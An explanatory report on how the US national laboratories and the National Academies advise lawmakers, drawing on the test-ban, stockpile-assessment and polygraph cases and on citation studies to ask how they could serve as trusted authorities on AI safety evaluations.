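# National Laboratories and the National Academies as Advisers to Lawmakers on AI Safety

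## What are the national laboratories and the National Academies, and how do they advise lawmakers?

The national laboratories of the US Department of Energy and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine are two of the oldest sources of technical advice to the United States government. The laboratories are 17 research sites whose scientists work on nuclear weapons, energy, physics and computing. Contractors run all but one. The National Academies are private nonprofit bodies that advise the government under an 1863 charter, chiefly through reports by committees of volunteer experts. Neither the laboratories nor the Academies make policy, but officials turn to them when the technical facts of a dispute are hard for outsiders to judge, as they now are in AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

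A member of Congress who must vote on an AI bill hears claims that cannot all be true. An executive testifies that the company's newest model gives no real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and a researcher tells the same committee that it does. Another witness says the danger is imaginary and the bill would help foreign competitors. Checking the claims about the model takes an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation requires access to the model, a lot of computing power, and people who can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous. For some weapons questions, those people also need security clearances. Congressional offices don't have the computing power and have few people with the expertise, so the member can't check the claims and has to decide which witness to believe.

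Congress has other advisers, including the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is Congress's own auditor, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Until 1995, Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment.

### The laboratories

The Department of Energy's *Office of Science Laboratories* groups the department's 17 national laboratories by the part of the department that oversees them. Ten belong to the Office of Science, which pays for most of the department's basic research. Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, usually called the weapons laboratories, belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear stockpile. The other four belong to offices that handle environmental cleanup or particular kinds of energy.

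Federal employees run only one of the laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Universities, nonprofit organizations and companies run the rest under contract, an arrangement that dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb. Gallo (2026), in the Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, explains that the government used contractors because its rules on pay and hiring made it hard to recruit scientists, and many of those rules do not apply to contractors. The Department of Energy's *2024 Corporate Overview* (2024) also says that contractor operation has helped keep the laboratories vital, though the department is not a neutral judge of its own system. The operators and spending below come from Gallo's list of February 2026.

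| Laboratory | Overseen by | Operator | Federally funded R&D, fiscal 2024 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | NNSA | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | 4,584.0 |
| Los Alamos | NNSA | Triad National Security | 3,918.3 |
| Lawrence Livermore | NNSA | Lawrence Livermore National Security | 2,188.8 |
| Oak Ridge | Office of Science | UT-Battelle | 2,091.2 |
| Pacific Northwest | Office of Science | Battelle Memorial Institute | 1,585.7 |
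| Lawrence Berkeley | Office of Science | University of California | 1,140.3 |
| Argonne | Office of Science | UChicago Argonne | 1,075.8 |
| Brookhaven | Office of Science | Brookhaven Science Associates | 747.5 |
| SLAC | Office of Science | Stanford University | 527.4 |
| Fermilab | Office of Science | Fermi Forward Discovery Group | 423.7 |
| Thomas Jefferson | Office of Science | Jefferson Science Associates | 181.7 |
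| Princeton Plasma Physics | Office of Science | Princeton University | 135.7 |
| Ames | Office of Science | Iowa State University | 38.7 |
| Idaho | Other office | Battelle Energy Alliance | 1,594.1 |
| National Laboratory of the Rockies | Other office | Alliance for Energy Innovation | 847.8 |
| Savannah River | Other office | Battelle Savannah River Alliance | 250.4 |
| National Energy Technology Laboratory | Other office | Federal government | Not on the list |

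The three weapons laboratories account for almost exactly half of the $21.3 billion in the table.

The 16 contractor-run sites are all federally funded research and development centers, a legal status held by 41 centers across the federal government. Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, sets the terms. A center exists to meet a long-term research need that neither an agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. Its staff get more access to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, than a normal contractor would. In exchange, the center must operate "in the public interest with objectivity and independence", stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the agency that sponsors it. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms.

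A laboratory's access is attractive to a lawmaker with a question about an AI model, because the laboratory already has people and procedures for handling government and company secrets. Its "independence" is less straightforward. The sentence that calls for it also requires full disclosure to the sponsor, which for all of these laboratories is the Department of Energy. The department also reviews the operator's performance and decides whether the contract continues.

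In practice, a laboratory's contract usually does continue. The regulation allows terms of up to five years and renewals of up to five more, on the theory that stability attracts good scientists. Gallo notes that Pacific Northwest has operated under the same contract since 1964. Congress tried to change this practice. From fiscal 1998 to fiscal 2009, its appropriations acts required a competition for each laboratory contract unless the Secretary of Energy granted a waiver and justified it to the appropriations committees. The department now decides case by case whether to hold a competition. In 2018 it gave Los Alamos to a new operator after health and safety problems, but the University of California, which had been part of the old management, was also a partner in the new one.

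Nearly all the laboratories' research money is federal. *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, puts the federal share of research spending at the 41 centers at 98.4 percent, or $31.3 billion of $31.8 billion. Businesses supplied $256.7 million. A companion table, *R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*, shows how much of that business money went to the weapons laboratories in the same year: about $46 million of $4.08 billion at Los Alamos, $20 million of $4.67 billion at Sandia and $16 million of $2.18 billion at Livermore. Losing one company's business would therefore barely reduce a weapons laboratory's funding. But a spending survey would miss free access to a company's model, and several laboratories now have agreements with AI companies. The federal money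 also doesn't all come from the Energy Department. At Sandia, the Defense Department provided $1.29 billion of the $4.61 billion in federal funds, according to *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*.

### How laboratory staff reach Congress

The laboratories advise lawmakers most visibly through testimony. On February 12, 2025, the directors of the Idaho, Los Alamos, Argonne and Livermore laboratories testified before the energy subcommittee of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology at the hearing *From Transformative Science to Technological Breakthroughs* (2025). Each director gave an oral statement, filed a longer written one and took questions, and Argonne's director later answered further questions in writing. Much of the contact is less formal, as when a committee aide telephones a scientist or a laboratory team briefs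 members behind closed doors, sometimes on classified matters. Congress can also require reports by law. That duty normally falls on the Secretary of Energy, whose department draws on the laboratories for the technical work.

Lobbying rules shape this advice. The Department of Energy will not reimburse a contractor for trying to influence legislation, directly or indirectly. An exception in the department's acquisition rules, headed *Lobbying and political activity costs*, covers "information or expert advice of a factual, technical, or scientific nature" on topics tied to the contract or to proposed legislation. The contractor may charge for such advice when a member of Congress, a member's staff or the staff of a relevant committee asks for it, and an oral request made on the spot is enough. The department's contracting officer can also direct the contractor to give it. A parallel exception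 covers advice to state legislators, and the version on FindLaw in January 2025 requires the contractor to tell them that it is not presenting the department's views.

So a Livermore scientist can explain to a Senate aide, at public expense, what a model did in a test, but cannot bill the government for a trip to Washington to urge a vote for an AI bill. These rules restrict funding, not speech, but in effect they make the laboratories wait to be asked. If nobody on a committee knows that a laboratory has run a relevant evaluation, the committee may never learn the result.

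### The National Academies

In March 1863, Abraham Lincoln signed the act that created the National Academy of Sciences. The act gave the Academy one public duty, which was to "investigate, examine, experiment, and report upon any subject of science or art" whenever a government department asked. The government would cover the expenses, but the Academy would receive no compensation. The engineering and medical academies followed a century later. All three are honor societies that elect their own members, but the committees that write reports also include many experts who are not members.

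The National Academies' charter provides no annual budget for advice. Federal agencies contract for most studies individually. Foundations, states and companies pay for others, and the Academies sometimes use their own funds. The Academies describe their product as "independent, objective advice", but they depend on a changing list of customers, the largest of which is the government they advise.

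The watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO, 2021) complained that the Academies had taken millions of dollars from drug companies and had not fully disclosed those ties in a report on alleged overcharging by drug makers. By the group's count, two members of one 14-person committee had disclosed conflicts, and seven more had ties that the Academies had not disclosed.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act governs outside committees that advise federal agencies. In 1997, Congress gave the Academies their own rules in section 15 of the act. The National Academy of Sciences' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* explains that an agency may not use advice from an Academy committee unless the Academy has followed these rules. PolicyRisk, a website that restates federal statutes in plain language, lists the main ones. The agency must not manage or control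 the committee. The Academy must name the people it intends to appoint, give short biographies and invite comment, try to avoid conflicts of interest, keep most meetings open, and publish certain records. Nothing in the section stops a member of Congress from relying on a report produced without following the rules, although an opponent would point out the violation.

### A consensus study from request to release

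The Academies' main product is the consensus study, a report in which a volunteer committee agrees on findings that outside reviewers then examine. For example, in its appropriations act for fiscal 2016, Congress told the Department of Agriculture to have the Academies study how the government drew up the Dietary Guidelines, its official advice on what to eat. The first resulting report was *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017).

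Congress instructed a department to commission the report, and the department signed a contract with the National Academies, which printed the contract number at the front of the report. Before the Academies choose a committee, their staff and board members agree with the sponsor on the length and cost of the work and on a "statement of task", which sets out the exact questions the committee must answer. The executive committee of the governing board of the National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm, must then approve the task, work plan and budget, according to the National Academies. Negotiating the statement of task is the sponsor's best chance to shape the outcome. For example, a committee asked to review how the government picks its nutrition advisers will not give dietary advice. Similarly, a committee asked about the economic promise of AI will have little to say about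 loss of control, in which a system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot reliably stop it.

The National Academies then appoint committee members provisionally, and the public has 20 calendar days to comment on the appointments, according to the Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. Staff look for a balance of views as well as expertise. Under the Academies' policy, a person with a conflict of interest may serve only if the conflict is unavoidable, meaning that the Academies could find nobody else who had the necessary expertise, was available and had no conflict. The Academies must disclose any such exception when they form the committee and again in the report. The disclosures had appeared only online until the policy changed, as The Scientist's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* reported in May 2017.

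Critics doubt that the screening works. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, reviewed Academy panels and alleged serious breaches of the 1997 rules on both conflicts and balance. It counted as a conflict any financial tie in the previous five years to a company or industry relevant to the committee's topic. The group chose the five-year window itself, so its count alone does not prove that the Academies broke their policy. The number of conflicts found depends heavily on the definition used, and this problem is worse in AI, where many of the people who best understand frontier models (the most capable current models) work or used to work for the companies that build them.

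The committee then collects evidence by reading the research literature, hearing from people with direct knowledge of the problem, taking written submissions and making its own inquiries. Under the Academies' procedures, which the Environmental Protection Agency reprinted in EPA's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016), the committee's information-gathering meetings are open to the public with few exceptions. In October 2016, Reed, a staff member of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, spoke at one held by the Dietary Guidelines committee. She later wrote on the group's blog, in *Advancing Scientific Integrity Through Federal Advisory Committees* (2017), that the committee's first charge was to suggest how the government could choose its nutrition advisers with more transparency, less bias and a wider range of viewpoints.

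Committee members draft the report in private and argue until all of them can sign it, though a member may dissent. The draft then goes to experts who had no part in writing it, and the committee has to answer their comments. GAO's *Federal Research* (1998) reports that an Academy review committee examines the report before the sponsoring agency or the public receives it. This order of events matters most for independence. The sponsor pays for the study and frames the question but does not edit the report. The Dietary Guidelines report came out on February 3, 2017, about four months after the public meeting that Reed attended. Around a release, committee members and Academy staff usually brief the sponsor and the congressional offices that wanted the study, and the chair may testify. Nobody is obliged to follow the report's recommendations.

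Four months is quick, and the subject was narrow. Consensus studies on large questions commonly take a year or two from contract to release. In that time, a developer could replace the AI models the committee set out to discuss.

The Academies have a faster format, the rapid expert consultation, which they used heavily in the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic. A few specialists write a short paper on a narrow question for which evidence already exists, and the institution reviews it before release. The process can take only weeks, sometimes days, because it leaves out what gives a consensus study its weight. The paper has no large, balanced committee behind it, represents only its authors' views, and makes no policy recommendations. A senator could use it to learn what researchers currently understand about one kind of model failure, but it would provide little political cover for a hard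 vote.

### Measuring and weighing

Staff at a national laboratory can put questions to an AI model, record the answers and report how often the model gave usable help with a dangerous task. The Academies can't make such measurements, even though the 1863 charter includes the word "experiment", because they have no testbed, meaning a facility with the computers, data and procedures for running evaluations. Their committees weigh evidence that other people have produced and judge how much of it to believe.

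A laboratory's measurement may be exact and still mislead if the test was poor or the model has changed since, and a member of Congress is badly placed to notice either problem. An Academies committee is good at noticing such problems, but it needs evidence to weigh. If the important results are in company files or classified reports, an open committee may have to say that the evidence is insufficient, which is honest but doesn't much help a lawmaker who has to vote the next day. An obvious arrangement would have a laboratory run the tests and an Academies committee examine the methods, though this would take longer than either would alone.

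### What it would mean for lawmakers to trust them

Here, a trusted authority means a source that lawmakers consult, that members of both parties accept, and whose findings lawmakers act on. Each part needs its own evidence. Invitations to testify, requests for briefings and laws that order studies show consultation. Acceptance is harder to see, because members readily praise institutions when they risk nothing by doing so. Action means a vote, an appropriation or a rule that follows a finding. Preferably, the decision would have been different without the finding, since politicians also cite reports to support what they had already decided.

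The February 2025 hearing illustrates the difficulty with acceptance. Randy Weber, the Republican chairman from Texas, credited the laboratories with helping to develop hydraulic fracturing and fuel for advanced reactors. Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat, from North Carolina, spoke of energy storage, a cleaner grid and better climate forecasts, and attacked the administration's freeze on infrastructure money. Both admired the laboratories for work that suited their own programs. Such goodwill helps with budgets, but it is little evidence of how either member would treat a laboratory finding that contradicted their party's position on AI.

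In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash, Clark and colleagues argued that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when the information is credible, salient and legitimate at the same time. Information is credible if the evidence and reasoning are scientifically sound. It is salient, or relevant, if it answers a question that the decision maker actually has. It is legitimate if the people affected think the process is fair, unbiased and respectful of views that differ from the experts' own. *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on eruption warnings, notes that the argument rests on more than 30 case studies. These came from environment and development, not from weapons or software, but other researchers have applied the scheme in other fields, for instance in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*.

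These conditions can conflict. Months of public comment and outside review make an Academies report more credible and legitimate, but may delay it until it is no longer relevant. A rapid expert consultation is faster but loses some credibility and legitimacy. A laboratory's classified evaluation of a new model could be sound and relevant and still fail to persuade a skeptical member of Congress, who may not see how the staff ran the test and who knows that the department sponsoring the laboratory answers to the President.

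## When have lawmakers followed these bodies in earlier technical disputes?

Lawmakers' trust in scientific advisers is clearest in disputes where someone had a reason to reject the advice. In 1999 the Senate heard from the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories and then voted down a treaty banning nuclear tests. The directors also sign a yearly assessment of the condition of the country's nuclear weapons, and senators on both sides of the test-ban debate relied on it. In 2002 an Academies committee found that lie-detector tests could not reliably identify spies among the Energy Department's staff, and four years later the department cut back its testing program.

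### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would ban all nuclear test explosions, however small. The United States signed it in 1996, four years after its last test, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate in 1997. Ratification needed 67 votes.

Much of the argument was about how nuclear weapons age. The plastic in their explosives dries out and can leave cracks, and the plutonium would have to last longer than anyone had observed the metal aging. Senators had to judge whether the laboratories could still vouch for the weapons without occasional test explosions. The Energy Department's substitute for testing was the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which combined inspections, laboratory experiments, data from old tests and supercomputer simulations.

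On October 7, 1999, the directors of Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee about the stockpile stewardship program. Sandia's director, Robinson (1999), in *Statement of C. Paul Robinson*, said that laboratory directors' testimony was by tradition never vetted in advance. He told the senators he could not guarantee that the program would succeed, or even that anyone would be able to prove it had. Livermore's director, Tarter (1999), in *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban*, was more hopeful, giving a well-supported program an "excellent chance" but adding that it was "not a sure thing". Los Alamos's director, Browne (1999), in *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship*, was confident that a fully supported program would work, but said that budget shortfalls and a growing number of problems in the weapons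 were lowering his confidence each year.

All three directors attached conditions that dated from 1995, when the White House was deciding whether to seek a total test ban. Robinson recalled that officials asked the directors what it would take to get them "on board" and offered one safeguard after another until there were six. The directors cared most about Safeguard F, under which the President would be ready to withdraw from the treaty and resume testing if the laboratories could no longer certify a critical weapon.

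Because the testimony had so many conditions, each side in the Senate could quote parts of it. Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat who supported the treaty, pressed the directors to say whether they were on board. The next day Joseph Biden read their answers on the Senate floor, according to the Congressional Record (1999). Robinson said that he would accept stewardship as a substitute for the explosive tests used in certification. Tarter said that he could speak only about the program and that the treaty was the senators' job, but he said yes when asked whether he would rely on stewardship in place of testing if he had Safeguard F. Browne also said yes, provided that the money lasted. By then Levin had told the Foreign Relations Committee that the directors were on board "with the treaty", according to the transcript, *Testimony of Senators Robert Kerrey (D-NE), Carl Levin (D-MI), Richard Shelby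 (R-AL)* (1999). His claim went further than the answers Biden read, which were about a method of certifying weapons.

John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Armed Services Committee, answered Biden with testimony from earlier in the same hearing. Warner had asked when the new tools would be good enough to do the job. Browne and Tarter thought between 2005 and 2010, and Robinson guessed 10 to 20 years. Warner told the Foreign Relations Committee that honest experts disagreed, that this left a reasonable doubt, and that the Senate should take no step affecting vital security interests while such a doubt remained. Few scientific advisers could meet that standard. The directors had acknowledged that nobody could promise success, and under Warner's standard that was reason enough to reject the treaty.

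Both sides cited the same undisputed fact. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who led the opposition, said that laboratory leaders had admitted to finding problems that would once have prompted a nuclear test. Biden quoted a 1997 letter in which Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, said the same thing but explained that his staff had dealt with the problems without a test and that Livermore had checked the work.

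Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, questioned the directors' independence. He said they were executive branch employees who worked for the President, and he noted that the Secretary of Energy had testified at the same hearing. The directors actually worked for contractors, in Robinson's case a subsidiary of Lockheed Martin, but Sessions's suspicion had some logic. A director takes a risk by doubting his sponsor's policy but not by endorsing it, so a listener can reasonably give the doubt more weight. On October 8 the directors issued a joint statement saying they were confident that a fully supported program could maintain the weapons without testing. The Energy Department, which was campaigning for the treaty, published it as a press release, so senators who already suspected pressure had little reason to be reassured.

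The Senate rejected the treaty on October 13 by 51 votes to 48, with four Republicans in favor and one Democrat, Robert Byrd, voting "present". The hearing probably changed few votes. In *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (1999), the treaty advocate Daryl Kimball reported that Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, had polled his colleagues weeks earlier and felt confident of winning a quick vote. By October 5, two days before the directors' public testimony, many senators could see that support was not appearing. The American Institute of Physics's *Vote Scheduled on Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) warned that day that finding 67 votes would be a challenge. Kimball blamed partisan hostility to Clinton for the result. His disappointment may have biased that judgment, but the order of events supports him on the narrower point about the hearing.

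The laboratories may have had more influence earlier. In 1997 the directors of Livermore and Los Alamos answered written questions from Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who later helped lead the lobbying against the treaty. Their letters appear in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-267*. The directors' caution may have helped build the opposition that Lott later counted. Senators could also find eminent weapons scientists on either side. Foster, a former weapons designer, opposed ratification on technical grounds in *Statement of John S. Foster, Jr* (1999), while Garwin, who had contributed to the first thermonuclear weapons, testified in support.

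The Academies entered the dispute after the Senate vote. In 2002 an Academies committee published *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which concluded that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing weapons under the treaty if the weapons complex had adequate resources and used them properly. In 2012 a second committee reached a similar conclusion and found that both stewardship and the monitoring of foreign tests had improved since 2002. Neither committee took a position on ratification. The Senate has not voted on the treaty again, so neither report has had the chance to influence a vote.

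Senators in both parties consulted the directors and treated them as competent. But different senators took different messages from them, and there is little sign that the testimony decided any senator's vote.

### The annual assessment of the stockpile

During the test-ban debate, Warner said in passing that the stockpile was safe at the time, but he opposed the treaty because he doubted that anyone could say the same many years later. Biden agreed that the stockpile was currently safe. Both men were relying on an annual judgment that the laboratory directors had been making for only four years.

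Clinton created the process in 1995 as part of the safeguards. Each year, staff at the weapons laboratories collect information on every type of weapon, including inspection findings, experimental results, simulations and military reports. Managers and other scientists review the work. Each laboratory director then writes to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, who send the President a joint judgment. Tarter said the commander of the nation's strategic forces and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy departments, also gave advice.

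According to Robinson, each director's letter is meant to report whether the laboratory has found a problem that would require a nuclear test, so it conveys somewhat less than the full review behind it. In the first four rounds, no director found such a problem.

Congress had no legal right to these letters at first. The White House had agreed in 1995 to share the reports with Congress, including any minority reports, and in 1999 Robinson asked the senators to put that promise into law. Congress did so in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2003. The act requires each director to assess the weapons the director's laboratory is responsible for and to say whether a test is necessary. The two Secretaries must pass the directors' reports to the President unchanged, though they may add comments, and the President must forward them to Congress.

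A lawmaker has several reasons to believe the result. The directors must report every year, so they cannot stay silent when the answer is awkward, and the administration cannot ask only when it expects good news. The directors' names are also on the judgments, so everyone would know who had made a mistake. In February 1999, John C. Browne told a Senate subcommittee that he had personally certified the Los Alamos weapons as safe and reliable (*Testimony of John C. Browne*, 1999).

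The laboratories also check one another's work. Los Alamos and Livermore both design nuclear explosives and have competed for decades, so each has scientists with the knowledge to find the other's errors and some motive to look for them. Hecker's 1997 letter cited Livermore's review as a reason to believe his own laboratory's findings. Browne pointed out that the country had also conducted more than a thousand nuclear tests. Scientists could check whether a new simulation reproduced the results of an old test, although he acknowledged that some important processes had never been measured.

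The process has weaknesses as a model for independent advice, because the directors judge weapons that their own laboratories designed and most of the money for stewardship goes to those laboratories. In 1999 each director told the Senate that future confidence in the weapons depended on sustained funding. Biden thought their doubts were mainly about money and Safeguard F. The directors may well have been right, but they were also asking for money for their own laboratories.

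Lawmakers consulted the directors and accepted their judgment, but in the early rounds the directors told both parties what they wanted to hear, that the weapons worked and that testing did not have to resume. Even Warner, who voted against the treaty, said he would not recommend a test. Nobody can know whether both parties would act on a report that a critical weapon had failed until a director makes one.

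### The polygraph study

The polygraph, or lie detector, records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Police often use it to investigate a particular crime. In March 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets from the laboratories, the Energy Department began using it to screen staff who were not suspected of anything.

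Congress wanted more polygraph testing than the Department of Energy did. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that the program began with about 800 people, that the department proposed testing 3,000 in August 1999, and that Congress directed it to cover 13,000 that fall. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson replied in December that testing 800 would be enough. Congress expanded the program again the next year, over the objections of many laboratory scientists, who doubted that the test worked.

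The department then commissioned the Academies to review the evidence, and the study began in January 2001. While the committee was still working, Congress passed a law ordering the department to design a new polygraph program and to take the Academies' eventual findings into account.

The committee's report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, came out in October 2002 but is dated 2003. The committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies of specific incidents, usually mock crimes. It concluded that in such cases the polygraph could distinguish lying from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection. Screening is different because an examiner who asks whether someone has ever revealed classified information has no particular event in mind, and even an honest employee may not be sure of the answer. Spies are also extremely rare, and the committee used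 a worked example to show how that affects screening.

The committee imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90. The index measures how well a test separates two groups, not the percentage of correct answers. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The assumption was generous, since the median in the laboratory data was 0.86 and the committee expected real screening to do worse. An examiner can set a low threshold for failing, which catches most spies, or a high one, which spares most innocent people.

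| Threshold | People who fail | Spies caught | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 80 percent of spies | 1,606 | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 41 | 2 | 39 | 8 |

In the first row, the test catches 8 of the 10 spies but also fails 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 16 percent. Someone who fails therefore has about a half of one percent chance of being a spy (8 in 1,606). For every spy caught, investigators would have to clear about 200 loyal employees. The stricter threshold eliminates most false alarms, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

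The problem is the base rate, the share of spies in the group being tested. Suppose the department wanted half of the people who failed the sensitive test to be real spies. The test could then produce only 8 false alarms among the 9,990 innocent people, so its false alarm rate would have to fall from 16 percent to less than a tenth of one percent. The committee thought further work on the polygraph would bring only modest improvement.

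The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees. It also wrote that screening might deter some spies and prompt some confessions, because people believe the machine works. It added that if agencies used the polygraph at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation, not punishment.

These concessions made it easier for the department to resist. In April 2003, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced that screening would continue. He argued that the program was compatible with the Academies' findings because the department already treated a failed test only as a reason to investigate.

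The two senior members of the Senate energy committee objected. Jeff Bingaman, a Democrat, closely followed the Academies committee's reasoning when he warned that too many loyal employees would come under suspicion and too many spies would go undetected. Pete Domenici, the Republican chairman, said he hoped the Energy Department would reconsider. The two had sponsored the law that required a new program, according to a Washington Post article by Shankar Vedantam excerpted in *Can Polygraphs Detect Spies?*. That September, the deputy secretary told Congress that he had recommended cutting the number of people subject to polygraph screening from more than 20,000 to about 4,500. Under its final rule of 2006, the department stopped routine screening without a specific cause, except for a limited number of random tests, and expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in the first year.

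Congress wrote the study into law, senators from both parties accepted its findings, and the department changed a policy it had first tried to keep. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to lawmakers treating the advisory body as a trusted authority. But the findings also matched local interests. Both senators represented New Mexico, where Los Alamos and Sandia are major employers. The people at risk of a false accusation were their constituents, many of whom had opposed the polygraph tests from the start. Domenici, who voted against the test-ban treaty, did not generally defer to scientists. The department had also wanted a smaller program since 1999, and even after the reform it planned to test about three times as many people as it had at the beginning.

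The same finding had less effect elsewhere in government. The committee's conclusion about screening applied to federal agencies in general, but the law required only the Energy Department to respond. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) counted at least 20 federal polygraph programs. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon increased its screening tests in 2008, and that the now-closed Office of Technology Assessment had reached much the same conclusion about polygraph evidence in 1983. Congress still expanded the Energy Department's program in 1999 and 2000.

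### Conditions for following the advice, and AI

The polygraph committee had an advantage over the later test-ban committees because an agency already had a legal duty to respond to its work. That duty gave Bingaman and Domenici something to enforce when Abraham tried to carry on as before, though it did not force the Energy Department to agree with the committee. Congress could do the same for AI by ordering an agency, before a study's findings are known, to revise a rule in light of them. Members would be committing themselves to an answer they might dislike, which is harder once companies and parties have taken firm positions, as many already have on AI.

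Lawmakers also agreed more readily about the present than about the future. Warner and Biden both accepted that the weapons worked in 1999 but disagreed about whether anyone could certify them in 2015. AI evaluations will probably produce the same pattern. A skeptical senator may accept a laboratory's measurement of a particular model, but a forecast of what models will do in five years leaves senators much more room to choose the expert they prefer, as they have also done in disputes over climate change.

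AI evaluators have no equivalent to the historical data behind the stockpile assessment. The weapons scientists could compare their predictions with more than a thousand explosions, and the designs they assessed changed slowly. AI evaluators have only a few years of results, many of them from models that companies have since replaced. They often cannot say how well a test result predicts harm outside the laboratory, because they have few cases to compare it with.

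Cross-checking would be easier to reproduce. Livermore could repeat a Los Alamos evaluation of an AI model, and a director could sign the result, much as the directors do for warheads. The obstacle is access, because private companies own most frontier models and can decide who sees them and for how long, whereas the government owns the nuclear weapons and can order two laboratories to examine the same one. Without a law or a firm agreement, a company could refuse the second test.

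The polygraph arithmetic also applies to AI systems that screen for rare misuse. Suppose a company screens a million users, 100 of whom are trying to build a weapon, with a monitor that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The monitor would flag about 10,000 people, but only 90 of them would be trying to build a weapon. A lawmaker who heard only that the monitor catches 90 percent of weapon builders would overestimate how likely a flagged user is to be dangerous.

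## What do surveys and citation studies show about lawmakers' trust in scientific advice?

In the test-ban and polygraph disputes, senators from both parties listened to scientists, but two disputes are a small sample. Political scientists have since counted what congressional committees cite and whom they invite to testify, surveyed officials about trust, and run experiments on state legislators. Their results suggest that lawmakers who hear from scientists don't necessarily trust them. House committees invite researchers at about the same rate under either party, but committees under Democratic control cite more science. Democrats in and around government are also far more likely than Republicans to call the National Academies very trustworthy. None of these studies measures trust in the national laboratories.

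### What policy documents cite

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) compares the research that the two parties cite. Its sample, which ends in 2021, comes from Overton, a database of policy documents and their references. The sample consists of 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing records and 191,118 publications from 121 American think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. The researchers matched the scientific references in these documents to Dimensions, a database of 122 million publications, to find each cited paper's field, age and standing among scientists.

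The share of policy documents with at least one scientific reference rose from under 20 percent in 1995 to more than 35 percent in 2020, by the study's estimate. A January 2024 draft by Furnas, LaPira and Wang used the raw share instead and found a rise from 5 percent to nearly 30 percent, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its size.

Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control, after adjusting for the year and the committee. Furnas and colleagues also found that when a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents had on average 196 more scientific citations in the following two-year Congress. The gap was larger among think tanks, where documents from the left were more than five times as likely to cite science as documents from the right.

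The parties also cite different papers. Only 5 to 6 percent of the papers in the sample had citations from both sides, partly because a paper with a single citation can't have one from each. The researchers therefore looked only at papers with two or more citations and calculated how much overlap there would be if party made no difference. For congressional documents, they expected 58.7 percent of these papers to have citations from both parties, but found 31.1 percent. For think tanks, they expected 50.6 percent and found 20.5 percent.

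For example, the left-leaning Urban Institute and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute each published a document on the minimum wage. The Urban Institute cited several papers on how a higher minimum wage affects income distribution, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost only papers on employment and labor supply. Both could claim to rely on research, but they had only one paper in common among the 62 they cited between them.

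The citation gap does not prove that Republicans ignore evidence. They may get more of it from sources the study did not count, although a preliminary check of hearing witnesses found no sign that Republicans relied more on people from outside research. Scientists are also mostly Democrats, as the researchers point out, and may choose questions that interest Democratic lawmakers more.

A citation doesn't show that anyone in Congress believed the paper. Hearing records consist mainly of transcripts and witnesses' prepared statements, so many of the citations are the witnesses' own, and the minority party chooses some of the witnesses. Even in a committee report, an aide may have found the paper to support a decision the chair had already made. Counting citations can just as easily understate lawmakers' trust, because a senator may change a vote after a closed briefing by a Livermore scientist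 without citing anything.

Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, looked more closely at the papers that both parties cite. Computer science had some of the lowest overlap, at 20 to 25 percent of what chance would produce, compared with about half in energy and economics. Papers cited by both parties also tended to be older and were less likely to be preprints, which have not yet passed peer review. Research on AI safety is mostly recent, and much of it circulates as preprints. If the pattern holds, the parties will be slow to cite the same AI studies.

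The computer science figure is weak evidence about AI safety, though. The congressional documents run only through the end of the 116th Congress in January 2021, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Furnas and Wang also caution that the two parties may interpret the same paper differently, much as Helms and Biden did with the evidence on aging weapons.

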